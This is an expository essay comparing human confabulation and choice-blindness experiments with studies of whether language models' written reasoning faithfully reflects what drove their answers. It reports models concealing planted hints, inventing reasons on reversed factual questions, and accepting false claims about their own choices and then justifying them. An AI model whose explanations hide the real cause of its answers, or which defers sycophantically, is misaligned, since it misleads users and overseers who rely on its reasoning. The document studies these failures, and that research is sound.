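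The measure is generous. Suppose 100 responses switch to the hinted answer and 10 of them mention the hint. Faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84, though the model is equally open in both cases. An applicant who receives only one explanation still has a one in ten chance of hearing the real cause. Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that they are picking out a few lucky honest responses. They reply that luck should produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But a difference in base rates alone can produce a steep curve for one hint and a flat curve for another. If a model mentions the professor in 10% of responses and the squares in 0.1%, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is about 0.81 for the professor and 0.02 for the squares.

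Scoring errors add up in the same way. The model that judged whether an explanation mentioned the hint was right in only 36% of the cases it flagged, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. If 10 explanations in 100 really mentioned the hint, it would flag about nine, and about three of those would be correct. The overall rate would look about right, but with sixteen attempts, one false alarm is enough to count as disclosure. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots tests and a related test on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and got similar results. That check supports their claim that the reasoning matters, but it doesn't support the faithful@k curves.

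### Why the professor gets a mention

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a human recommendation, but not tags or squares, as worth acknowledging, perhaps because models tend to agree with people. People probably make the same distinction. "The professor told me" is a respectable reason for an answer, and a student who had followed such advice would have little trouble saying so. The black squares are more like the position of a pair of stockings, which nobody would offer as a reason for choosing it. Studies that compare models given a professor's advice with people influenced by position therefore vary the kind of cue as well as the subject.

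A further experiment measured how much each hint affected the answer directly and how much it did so through the model's written reasoning. The researchers saved the reasoning that a model wrote with and without the hint. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the reasoning written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning written with it. For example, if the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the reasoning influenced by it, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.45 with only the reasoning influenced by it, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35.

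With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models, even though the reasoning they used didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, and the indirect effect with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava's explanation is that the tags simply give the answer away, so the model has little left to do but justify it, whereas the subtler squares work through the reasoning. (A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, behaved differently. With metadata its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.)

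These results show that the reasoning sometimes affects the answer, but not that readers can learn from it why the model answered as it did. Claude 1.0's argument that Wayne Rooney's shot sounded like American football may well have helped produce its answer, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the model would give the opposite answer without the planted bias. A hint that works through the reasoning can distort every step without being mentioned in any of them. Calling such an explanation "incomplete" is too mild, because it misleads the reader more than a list of good reasons with one left out.

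The milder word fits some cases, but it fits people too. A student who named Tide may have been influenced by both "ocean-moon" and the box in his mother's kitchen. If models get credit for naming one real cause and omitting another, he should get the same credit for mentioning only the box.

### Contradictions that nobody planted

Planted hints, such as a row of black squares in the prompt, are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for unmentioned influences on models' answers to plain factual questions. It asked models, for example, whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. One answer should be yes and the other no, but some models tended to give the same answer to both questions and argue for it each time.

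In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said that India's Ajay River is not south of Salar de Arizaro, an Argentine salt flat, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often said no again, this time giving the reason that the two are on different continents and "south" would mean little. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, and to the second 126 times.

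The researchers collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to questions of that type leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points, and the correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean.

| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful |
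|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

The 0.04% is two pairs out of 4,834. It isn't comparable to the 75% of cases in which the same model failed to acknowledge a hint in Chen and colleagues' test, because the denominators differ. Chen and colleagues divided by the number of answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues divided by the total number of pairs. If a bias changes a model's answers in 20 pairs out of 1,000 and the model never mentions it, 2% of pairs are unfaithful and the verbalisation rate is zero. The low percentages therefore show only that strong hidden biases of this kind were rare, and aren't evidence that models disclose their biases outside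 artificial experiments.

The figures near the bottom of the table also deserve some caution. The rates were 3.2% to 19.6% in earlier versions of the study, and fell after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. A human check suggested that about 2% of the remaining pairs were still ambiguous, which is more than the unfaithfulness rate of several models. A model may also retrieve different facts when a question is worded differently, so one that gives a film two release dates could be recalling badly rather than rationalising. Arcuschin and colleagues think this can't explain every case, because for the typical model about 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved a change of argument with no such inconsistency in the facts.

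Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when it could think for longer. With a low limit on thinking, it sometimes responded that it lacked the information to answer. With the highest limit, it was much less likely to respond this way, and on some questions it invented reasons for a yes or a no. Coltheart and Turner's definition of confabulation includes answering instead of saying "I don't know", and the model did this more when it had more room to explain. Zaman and Srivastava found the reverse with planted hints, where more attempts at an explanation led to more disclosure, at least for the hint involving a professor.

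This design is closer to the stocking study than the planted hints are. The influence comes from the arrangement of the options or the wording, not from a recommended answer, and the explanations don't mention it. Researchers could also ask people the reversed questions, but they would have to give each version to different people or wait until participants had forgotten the first version.

### People and models on nearly the same task

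*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a shared test because it borrows the method of comparing reported weights with actual ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked it in fresh conversations how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

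| Reported against actual weights | Correlation |
|---|---|
| People choosing homes (two studies) | 0.80 and 0.86 |
| People choosing films | 0.57 |
| Outsiders judging someone else's choices (homes, films) | about 0.63 and 0.32 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, newly learned preferences | 0.54 and 0.50 |
| The same, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 and 0.75 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences they already had | 0.46 and 0.40 |
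| The same, after training in accurate reporting | 0.71 and 0.70 |

The models could not have guessed the random weights from common sense. Reports from versions without the first round of training hardly correlated with the weights (0.10 and −0.01). The models also could not infer the weights from their own choices, since no choice appeared in the conversation. Some information about the learned preferences was therefore available to them when they reported. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that this was introspection, because learning to choose like Macbeth might also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences.

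They compare the trained models' accuracy with the human figure of about 0.80 and suggest that the two are similar. That comparison favours the models, because they had practised on correct reports and the people had not. Before this training, the models did worse than people choosing homes and slightly worse than people choosing films. On the preferences they already had, the models scored between the two groups of outsiders. They may have been using general knowledge to infer what such a character would want, as an outsider would.

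Other differences favour the people. They reported on choices they had just made, after being told to watch how they made them, whereas the models had no choices to look back on. The human figures also average a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figures pool all the attributes of all the characters. When Morris and colleagues pooled their participants, the strength of the relationship was 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. These results are closer to the models', though the measure is still not quite the same.

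### What a matched test would need

Plunkett and colleagues and Morris and colleagues both asked about attributes that count as reasons for a choice. Neither planted a cue, so their studies can't settle whether people and models are equally likely to omit one from their explanations. A matched test would give recruiters and models the same pairs of CVs, with the order of the two CVs randomized. In some pairs, a note from a senior colleague would also recommend one candidate, chosen at random. The note would correspond to the professor, and the order to the black squares.

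Each recruiter would have to judge several hundred pairs to give a usable estimate of her order bias, and she might not tolerate that many. If she picked the first candidate in 60 pairs out of 100, she might be biased, but about 1 unbiased recruiter in 18 would end up at least that far from 50 by chance. The models would judge the same pairs once, so that the researchers could estimate their bias in the same way, and then again with the candidates in each pair swapped. Comparing the two runs would show how many decisions the order had changed, and therefore how far to trust the estimates for people.

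Half the recruiters and half the model runs would reason aloud before choosing, and the rest would explain their choice afterwards. All of them would then answer direct questions about the order, the note and a decoy that had no effect, such as the typeface. The decoy is needed because people can credit something that didn't help them, as Maier's participants did with a useless hint. Human readers would score the explanations without being told which came from models, though the style might give some away.

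The score should also penalise false claims of influence, which a verbalisation rate doesn't count. Suppose that 60% of the recruiters whom the order strongly influenced say that it affected them, as do 50% of those whom it hardly influenced, and that the figures for the models are 30% and 5%. The verbalisation rate would rank the recruiters first, because they mention the order twice as often when it mattered, even though the models would have better self-knowledge, since their answers distinguish much better between cases where the order mattered and cases where it didn't.

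## How far people act on the reasons they have given

A recruiter who gives experience as a reason and then picks experienced people may have valued experience all along. To test whether giving the reason affected the later choice, an experimenter has to get people to defend a view they did not hold before, and then see what they do. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden did this with a card trick.

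### The swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the cards face down and slid one across the table. For six of the pairs, the participant picked up the card and explained their choice. In three of those six, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each card, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected.

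Participants objected on the spot to 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, described the trick, and let anyone who then claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped photographs. Including these later reports, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more than those who had two or five seconds, but they still caught at most 27% of the swaps between dissimilar faces as they happened. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would spot the swaps if their task were to look for them.

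Most participants explained choosing the swapped face as readily as they explained a real choice. Some of their reasons fitted only the new face, as when someone who picked a blonde woman says they chose her for her dark hair. Others fitted only the original face, as when someone praises the smile of a woman who looks solemn in the new photograph, so participants sometimes kept their original reason after the swap.

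The trick gets round Smith and Miller's objection that group results do not show which individuals are wrong about themselves. Whenever a swap goes unnoticed, the experimenter knows that this particular person did not choose the face she is defending. (Why she preferred the other one is still unknown.)

### Choosing between the same faces again

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the trick with 40 people and added a second round. In the first round, participants again explained their choices for six pairs, three of them swapped, and rated the faces. In the second, they went through all the pairs again, without swaps or explanations.

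Participants chose the same face as before in 93.3% of the ordinary pairs but only 56.6% of the swapped pairs. When they had not detected the swap, the figure fell to 43.8%, so in more than half of those cases they now chose the face they had originally turned down. The effect also appeared when they rated the faces one at a time at the end of the session. On a ten-point scale, the face they had originally chosen scored 1.2 points higher than the other in ordinary pairs, but only 0.2 points higher in swapped pairs.

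The swap matters here because older experiments on this question had a flaw. Since the 1950s, psychologists had asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two that they liked about equally, and rate everything again. People rated the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower, which seemed to show that choosing changes what people like. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen had people rate paintings twice and only then choose. The ratings moved apart in the same way, although the choice came too late to have caused the change. If the first rating measured a preference badly, that preference can produce both the choice and the later rating. With a swap, the experimenter determines which face a person believes she chose, so her existing taste can't explain why her preference shifts towards it.

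Peters argues that people live up to their reasons, partly on the evidence that participants in this experiment "kept selecting" the face they had defended. That overstates the result, because 43.8% of the time they went back to their first choice even though they had not noticed the swap. They had also explained every swapped choice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of believing they had chosen the face. Someone who took the wrong photograph without explaining the choice might have come to like it just as much.

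A second choice in the same session also doesn't show that the change in preference lasts. Taya and colleagues reported in 2014 that swapped faces changed people's preferences at first but had no effect a week later. Tali Sharot and colleagues, however, found that changes in how people rated holiday destinations lasted two to three years. The researchers had led participants to believe they had made a choice guided by subliminal images. People can say little about their reasons for such a choice, so a false belief about one's choice may be able to change preferences for years even when people do little to explain it.

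### Voting intentions before an election

Politics is a harder test than faces because people have often thought about their political views and argued over them. Shortly before a Swedish general election, Lars Hall and colleagues (2013) asked people how they meant to vote and gave them a survey on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The researchers used sleight of hand to alter enough answers to place each person in the opposite camp. They then asked participants to explain the altered answers, added up their scores, and asked again how they meant to vote.

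Participants noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers. Afterwards, as many as 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, compared with at most 10% of voters in the opinion polls.

Being willing to consider a switch is very different from switching. Because the election was so near, the researchers had to tell participants about the trick soon afterwards and show them their original answers, so the study cannot show whether the effect would have lasted until polling day. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the researchers invited everyone with altered answers to argue for those answers.

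Strandberg's doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, is based on studies run close to real elections. Strandberg concludes that confabulated reasoning plays an important part in changing people's attitudes. An experiment can support that conclusion only if it stops some people from giving reasons.

### Half the participants explain themselves

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, the first with 140 participants and the second with 232. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as that all elementary school pupils should be offered free help with homework. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of those four marks to the other side of the scale.

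One randomly chosen group read each statement aloud and said where the mark was and what it meant, for example "I agree with that to some extent". The other group did the same and then had to explain why. Anyone who thought a mark was wrong could change it. A few minutes later, and again after about a week, everyone filled in a paper survey that repeated the statements.

Participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest. The table shows sums of the estimates from an analysis that pools the two experiments.

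| Average move towards the false answer, in points out of 100 | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the altered answer and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Accepted the altered answer without giving reasons | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Corrected the altered answer after being asked for reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Corrected the altered answer without being asked for reasons | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Among people who accepted the false answer, those who gave reasons had moved about twice as far a week later as those who did not. At that point, people's answers were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original ones in 41% of accepted cases in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For answers that had not been altered on the tablet, the figures were 12% and 17%. By comparison, a well-known American study of door-to-door canvassing found that conversations of around ten minutes moved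 attitudes towards transgender people by about 10 points in 100.

### Who was left to compare?

The comparison in the table has a weakness, because having to give reasons may affect who accepts an altered answer. People who had to give reasons corrected 53.3% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 55.6% in the second, compared with 43.6% and 45.7% for people who did not. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if it is real, trying to argue for a false answer helps some people notice that it is false. Those who still accept it are then a more selected group than those who accept it without having to explain, and may hold weaker views that are easier to change.

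Random assignment guards against bias only when everyone in one group is compared with everyone in the other, including those who corrected the answer. In that comparison, being asked for reasons added about 3 points to the shift in each experiment, but neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.23 and p = 0.085). These results therefore do not establish whether asking people for reasons changes their attitudes on average.

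It seems unlikely, though, that selection produced the whole difference in the table. Out of every 100 altered answers, participants accepted about 55 when they only had to confirm them and about 45 when they also had to explain. Suppose that explaining had no effect except to help people catch ten more of the errors. The same 45 answers would then have shifted by about 20 points in either group. For all 55 to average only 10.5, the other ten would have had to move about 33 points *away* from the false answer that the participants had just accepted. Nothing in the results suggests that people react like that. (The sum assumes that anyone who accepts an answer after explaining it would also have accepted it without explaining.)

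The most plausible reading is that asking for reasons helps some people catch the mistake but makes the rest more attached to it, so the two effects partly cancel out. An employer who makes recruiters justify their decisions might therefore help some notice a bad habit and encourage others to defend it.

### Commitment, memory or just more time?

The participants who gave no reasons still read the statement aloud and told the experimenter that they agreed with it, which is already an avowal. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding reasons to an avowal. It has no group that only saw the false mark and said nothing, so it cannot show whether stating a position has an effect of its own.

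The groups also differed in how long they spent on each answer. Someone who explains why pupils should get help with their homework thinks about that answer for longer, and may simply remember it better. In the second experiment, explanations lasted 93 seconds on average, and Strandberg and colleagues found that people who spoke for longer about an answer they accepted did not shift further. This is only weak evidence against a simple effect of time, because talkative people may differ from quiet ones in other ways. A better control group would have spent the same 93 seconds describing the policy without taking a side.

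On the mindshaping view, people follow their avowals because they have committed themselves in front of others. Strandberg and colleagues mention public commitment as a possible explanation, and suggest testing it by comparing someone in the role of a politician with someone in the role of an entertainer. They prefer the explanation that people often work out their own attitudes from what they have done, much as they work out other people's, so someone who believes she ticked "agree" has good evidence that she agrees. On the survey a few minutes later, participants who had accepted an altered answer had on average moved about halfway to it, roughly as one would expect if they gave equal weight to their memories of the original and altered answers. By the following week they had moved part of the way back.

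Nobody in the experiment held participants to what they had said. The experimenter had avoided arguing with them, and participants filled in the later surveys on paper. The shift therefore happened without the criticism that McGeer thinks keeps people's actions consistent with what they say, though people may have learned from years of such criticism to be consistent even when nobody is checking.

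The later surveys repeated the same statements, just as the face experiment repeated the same pairs, so a participant could do well by remembering her last answer. The recruiter has a harder task, because she has to apply "experience" to new candidates at the next vacancy. A comparable test in the face experiment would be whether people who claimed to have chosen a woman for her dark hair went on to prefer dark-haired women in new photographs. None of these experiments included such a test, so they show that people stick to a position they have defended, but not whether they apply their stated reason to new cases.

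### From saying to doing

The political experiments measured later attitudes by asking participants about them. Their evidence for a lasting effect is therefore that people who say they hold an attitude tend to say so again, whereas Peters's argument depends on people acting on the attitudes they report.

Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) give the best-known estimate of how much behaviour changes when intentions change. They pooled 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened an intention, such as to exercise, and then measured what people did. The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person therefore had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group, but outdid only about 64% of them in behaviour.

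So when people's intentions change, their behaviour changes too, by a little over half as much. If the recruiter's explanation makes her intend to choose by experience, it should have some effect on her decisions. But the estimate comes from treatments that strengthened people's intentions, and answering "why her?" may not do that. Many of the treatments were also campaigns designed to change behaviour, and could have worked partly in other ways, such as by teaching people how to do what they intended.

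Webb and Sheeran found that intentions had less effect where habits could take over or where people had little control over what they did. Picking the first name is the kind of thing people do out of habit, so the recruiter's intentions will probably have less effect on her choices. People can narrow the gap between intention and action by planning exactly what they will do and when. A recruiter who decides "when two CVs arrive, I will read the second one first" is more likely to change her decisions than one who has only said that experience matters, but she would have to suspect the order effect to think of such a plan.

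False beliefs can change behaviour outside a survey. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* describes an experiment in which researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that they had become ill after eating egg salad as children. A significant minority came to believe this, although they had earlier denied it, and these believers ate less egg salad, even four months later. However, the belief was about a past event, and participants did not have to defend a choice or a principle. The result makes it more plausible that a false avowal could also change behaviour, but does not show that it does.

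### Does it matter that people speak freely?

A large replication of the "induced compliance" experiments bears more directly on the idea of commitment. In the original experiments, psychologists got people to argue for something they disagreed with, such as higher tuition fees. People who felt free to refuse seemed to change their minds more than people who had no choice. According to cognitive dissonance theory, this was because freely saying something one does not believe is uncomfortable, and adopting the belief removes the discomfort. The result would fit the mindshaping view, since someone who chooses to say something is more committed to it than someone following orders.

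David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People wrote an essay against their own view, with or without being given a choice, or wrote one on a neutral topic. Having a choice made no significant difference to their attitudes, but both groups that wrote against their own view ended up significantly closer to the position they had argued for than the neutral-topic group did.

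This supports part of the feedback claim, since producing arguments for a position does seem to move people towards it. But if commitment caused the shift, people who had volunteered their arguments should have moved further than people who were told to write them, and they didn't. However, the essay writers knew the view was not their own, and the researchers measured their attitudes only shortly afterwards. In the Lund experiments, people believed they were explaining what they really thought, which is closer to the recruiter's situation. The replication therefore does not refute the idea that *sincere* avowals commit people, but it removes what had looked like good evidence for the role of commitment in general.

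### When people learn about the swap

As de Bruin and Strijbos concede, people in choice-blindness experiments often resist the truth at first. In the 2005 experiment with faces, 84% of those who had noticed nothing said that they would have noticed if someone had swapped their choices. When Johansson and colleagues revealed the swap, many were surprised and some did not believe it. The shoppers who gave the interviewer a worried glance had much less evidence than people to whom an experimenter can show the hidden card, because no one can show a shopper the moment when an item's position influenced her.

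People can be surprised by the trick and still learn from it. None of these studies measured the most important outcome here, whether people dropped the new preference once they knew where it had come from. Strandberg and colleagues explained the trick only after the last survey, so they can't say what participants thought a week after the explanation. They would have needed to tell half the participants about the trick straight away and the other half only at the end.

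The closest evidence comes from people who caught the error themselves. In the political experiments, those who corrected an altered answer hardly changed their views. The face experiments had a similar but slightly less clear result. People who detected a swap at some point in the session chose their original face again 82.5% of the time, almost twice as often as people who detected none. These results may partly reflect differences between the people who notice a change and those who don't. In the political experiments, people were more likely to correct an answer if they had been confident in their original view, and such people would probably have kept that view anyway.

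Correcting the answer did not always remove the effect completely. In the second political experiment, people who took longer to correct a false answer ended up with views slightly closer to it. The researchers had the impression that these participants often began to argue for the answer before backtracking. If so, starting to argue for an answer may be enough to shift an opinion a little. But people with weaker views would also take longer to spot a mistake and be easier to persuade, so the arguing may have had no effect of its own.

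### Self-government or suggestibility?

The evidence that people follow a false avowal is also evidence that someone else can choose the avowal for them. Suppose a student opposes free homework help for all pupils and marks her answer on a tablet. The program moves her mark to a random position on the supporting side of the scale and displays it as her own answer. She argues for free help, and a week later she mildly supports it. Her friends would now predict her answer better from her false explanation than from her original view. By Peters's standard, she has become more transparent, even though she holds her new opinion because the program moved her mark.

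Strandberg and colleagues do not think that this makes people irrational. They question why anyone should want attitudes so fixed that they would notice every swap, and they are encouraged that, in a time of polarised politics, people can find support for the other side when they start to reason. Their view has some merit. The student came up with her own arguments, since the experimenter supplied none, and she may have realised that the case for homework help was better than she had thought. Participants also rejected some of the swaps. They corrected more of the answers they had felt sure about, and those who did better on a short test of careful reasoning caught more swaps.

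However, the process works equally well in either direction. A participant who started out in favour of homework help would have found reasons against it, and would probably have drifted that way. If people governed themselves by their reasons, we would expect better reasons to have some advantage, but the experiments did not test this. Someone with bad intentions could show a recruiter a false record in which she had favoured "cultural fit" and ask her to explain why. If she accepted the record and the method worked as it did in Lund, she would come to value cultural fit more, and an applicant who relied on her explanation might predict her next decision quite well.

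Telling people about the swap would help separate the two. A student who drops her new opinion when she learns how she got it was misled about herself and is now correcting the mistake. If she keeps it because she still finds her own arguments convincing, she has changed her mind, and its odd origin matters no more than if a chance remark had started her thinking. She is better described as suggestible if she keeps the opinion but can no longer say what is good about it, or if she would have kept the opposite one just as firmly.

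## Whether a model's explanation changes its later answers in the same conversation

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It picks each one by processing its context, which is everything in the conversation so far, and then adds it to the context. The context includes the model's own earlier explanations and labels that show who wrote each message.

An earlier explanation can affect a model's later answers only if it stays in the context, and even then the model may give it a lot of weight or almost none. If the employer's software deletes the screening model's explanation before sending the next pair of CVs, the explanation can't affect the model's choice between them.

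### Does the reasoning change the answer?

Researchers first looked for such an effect within a single answer, between the chain of thought and the conclusion. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested a 2023 chatbot on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In some tests they cut the reasoning short at different points, and in others they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. The last two columns of the table show roughly how often the answer then differed from the original, averaged over the places where they intervened.

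| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer differs after a cut | Answer differs after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

Removing all of the reasoning changed more than 60% of the algebra answers but fewer than 10% of the answers on the three science sets. On the logic problems, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

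The mistakes show how closely a model can follow its own text. In one algebra problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the people own at least four. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, and it calculated 6%, even though the question still contained the correct figure. Because 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%.

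### Answers settled early

Current reasoning models write far more than the four sentences the 2023 model averaged, and much of that text may come too late to affect the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems that take several steps.

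They tried three ways of predicting each final answer from an early part of the reasoning. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They interrupted the model and made it answer, as in the 2023 test. They also gave the unfinished reasoning to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether that reasoning had reached an answer yet.

On the recall questions, the probe and the interruptions could often identify the final answer from the start, long before Gemini could find it in the text. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned more than 90% probability to the model's final answer before the model wrote anything, and that figure didn't change. On the hard science questions, all three methods started near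 chance and improved together, at least for DeepSeek-R1. The difference between easy and hard questions was smaller for GPT-OSS.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. The answer typically became stable in a sudden jump, often at a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. (The "commitment" in their title means only that the answer has stopped changing. It doesn't mean that the model has bound itself to anything.)

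Some of the text accompanies a real change in the model's answer. On one Python question, DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards an answer that was right for an older version of the language, noted the difference at step 38, and changed its answer. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues counted such moments, along with reconsiderations and backtracking, and found 4.5 per hundred steps in ordinary responses to the recall questions and 2.0 in responses where the probe was confident throughout. They could not establish whether writing "wait, this is Python 3" causes the model to change its answer or reports a change that has already happened. The order of the written remark and the change in the probe's prediction varied between models and question sets, and it also depended on how many steps they allowed between the two.

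Even when a model settles on an answer early and its written reasoning has no effect, different reasoning could still have changed the answer. The probe results concern only the reasoning the models actually wrote, whereas the inserted mistakes show how different text can affect the answer. The reasons that Hao and colleagues planted also had a large effect on what the models put in their lists.

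### Keeping to a first answer

Peters's argument concerns the next decision after the explanation. An experimenter can test whether earlier output affects a later answer by removing only that output. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* with several models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. Then they asked for a final answer, sometimes after giving advice from a fictitious second model. They left Gemma's first answer visible in half the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

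Gemma repeated its first answer in 67.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 86.9% when it was visible, a forward effect of 19 percentage points. Experiments on people cannot match this control over whether the first answer is visible.

When its first answer was visible, Gemma never changed it if the advice agreed or if there was no advice. All the changes came from the one-third of trials where the advice disagreed, so Gemma must have switched in about 39% of those.

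Some switching is reasonable. Suppose a model is 75% sure of B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should become

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56,

so it should be less sure but keep its answer. If the adviser had said B, its confidence should have risen to about 0.88. Kumaran and colleagues compared models with this standard and found that they gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that supported them. The models were stubborn when left alone and too easily moved when someone disagreed.

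Gemma's visible first answer was a single letter with no reason. The experiment therefore shows that a model tends to repeat a recorded answer, but it could not test whether a model follows a recorded reason.

### Swapped choices, for people and for models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran choice-blindness experiments on people and models, using the same kind of material. Developers often pay people to compare pairs of chatbot responses, then train models on their preferences. Wu recruited 50 people online for a task of this kind. Each compared 20 pairs and explained ten of the choices on a separate page that showed only the chosen response. For four of these ten choices, the page showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

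Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, or at least unmentioned. This is close to the 87% that participants failed to report at the time in the original experiment with faces. But the explanations participants gave in this experiment varied much more than you would expect from the 91%.

| What the explanation drew on | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant said that this was not the response they had chosen | 9% |
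| Details found in the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Details found in the swapped response | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Only the 21% clearly defended the wrong text. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed a worse one, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information" and repeated the claim about brightness. In the 34.5%, people seem to have explained their real choice from memory without checking the page. Nine participants raised no objection during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of the silence may have been politeness or hurry. (Language models sorted the explanations into these groups, and Wu reports checking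 their classifications by hand.)

Wu did not ask participants to choose again, so unlike the Swedish experiments, this one can't show whether defending a swapped response changed anyone's preference.

Wu then showed fifteen language models 200 pairs of responses. For each pair, the model picked the better response and gave its reasons. The next message misstated the choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked the model to elaborate. Nine of the fifteen models went along with the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials.

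When a model accepted a false claim about which response it had chosen, its explanation could look much like human confabulation. DeepSeek-V3 had picked response B because B moved the conversation towards practical steps, and had called A unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had picked A, it wrote that A directly addressed the user's request and that B introduced a confusing tangent.

The people's 91% and the models' 1.5% are not comparable, because the models' first choice was still in the conversation, while the people had to rely on memory. If the page had also shown participants a record of the response they had clicked, most of them would presumably have objected too.

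### Do the reasons hold the choice in place?

In another condition, Wu had the models begin with only a label, "A" or "B". Four of the fifteen then accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted the statement less often, and six almost always caught the error whether or not they gave reasons.

DeepSeek-R1 stood by B after arguing for it, but gave way half the time when it had not given an argument. This could be evidence of a forward effect, in which the model's stated reasons anchored its choice. Wu prefers a less flattering explanation, that some models only compare the user's statement with their own earlier text. A paragraph arguing for B gives them more to compare than a single letter does. Wu suggests that the models that kept their answer without such a paragraph reread the two responses.

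The simplest form of text matching doesn't explain the result, because the letter of the model's earlier choice was there in both conditions. A model that only looked up that letter would have found "B" and corrected the user. In four models, then, the explanation had an effect that the letter alone did not. But it might have worked just by mentioning B several times. An experimenter could test this by replacing the explanation with a paragraph of the same length that repeats the choice without giving reasons. If DeepSeek-R1 still caught the error, the reasons would not be what mattered. The six models that caught the error without an explanation may have reread the responses, as Wu suggests, or may just have been better at detecting a single letter.

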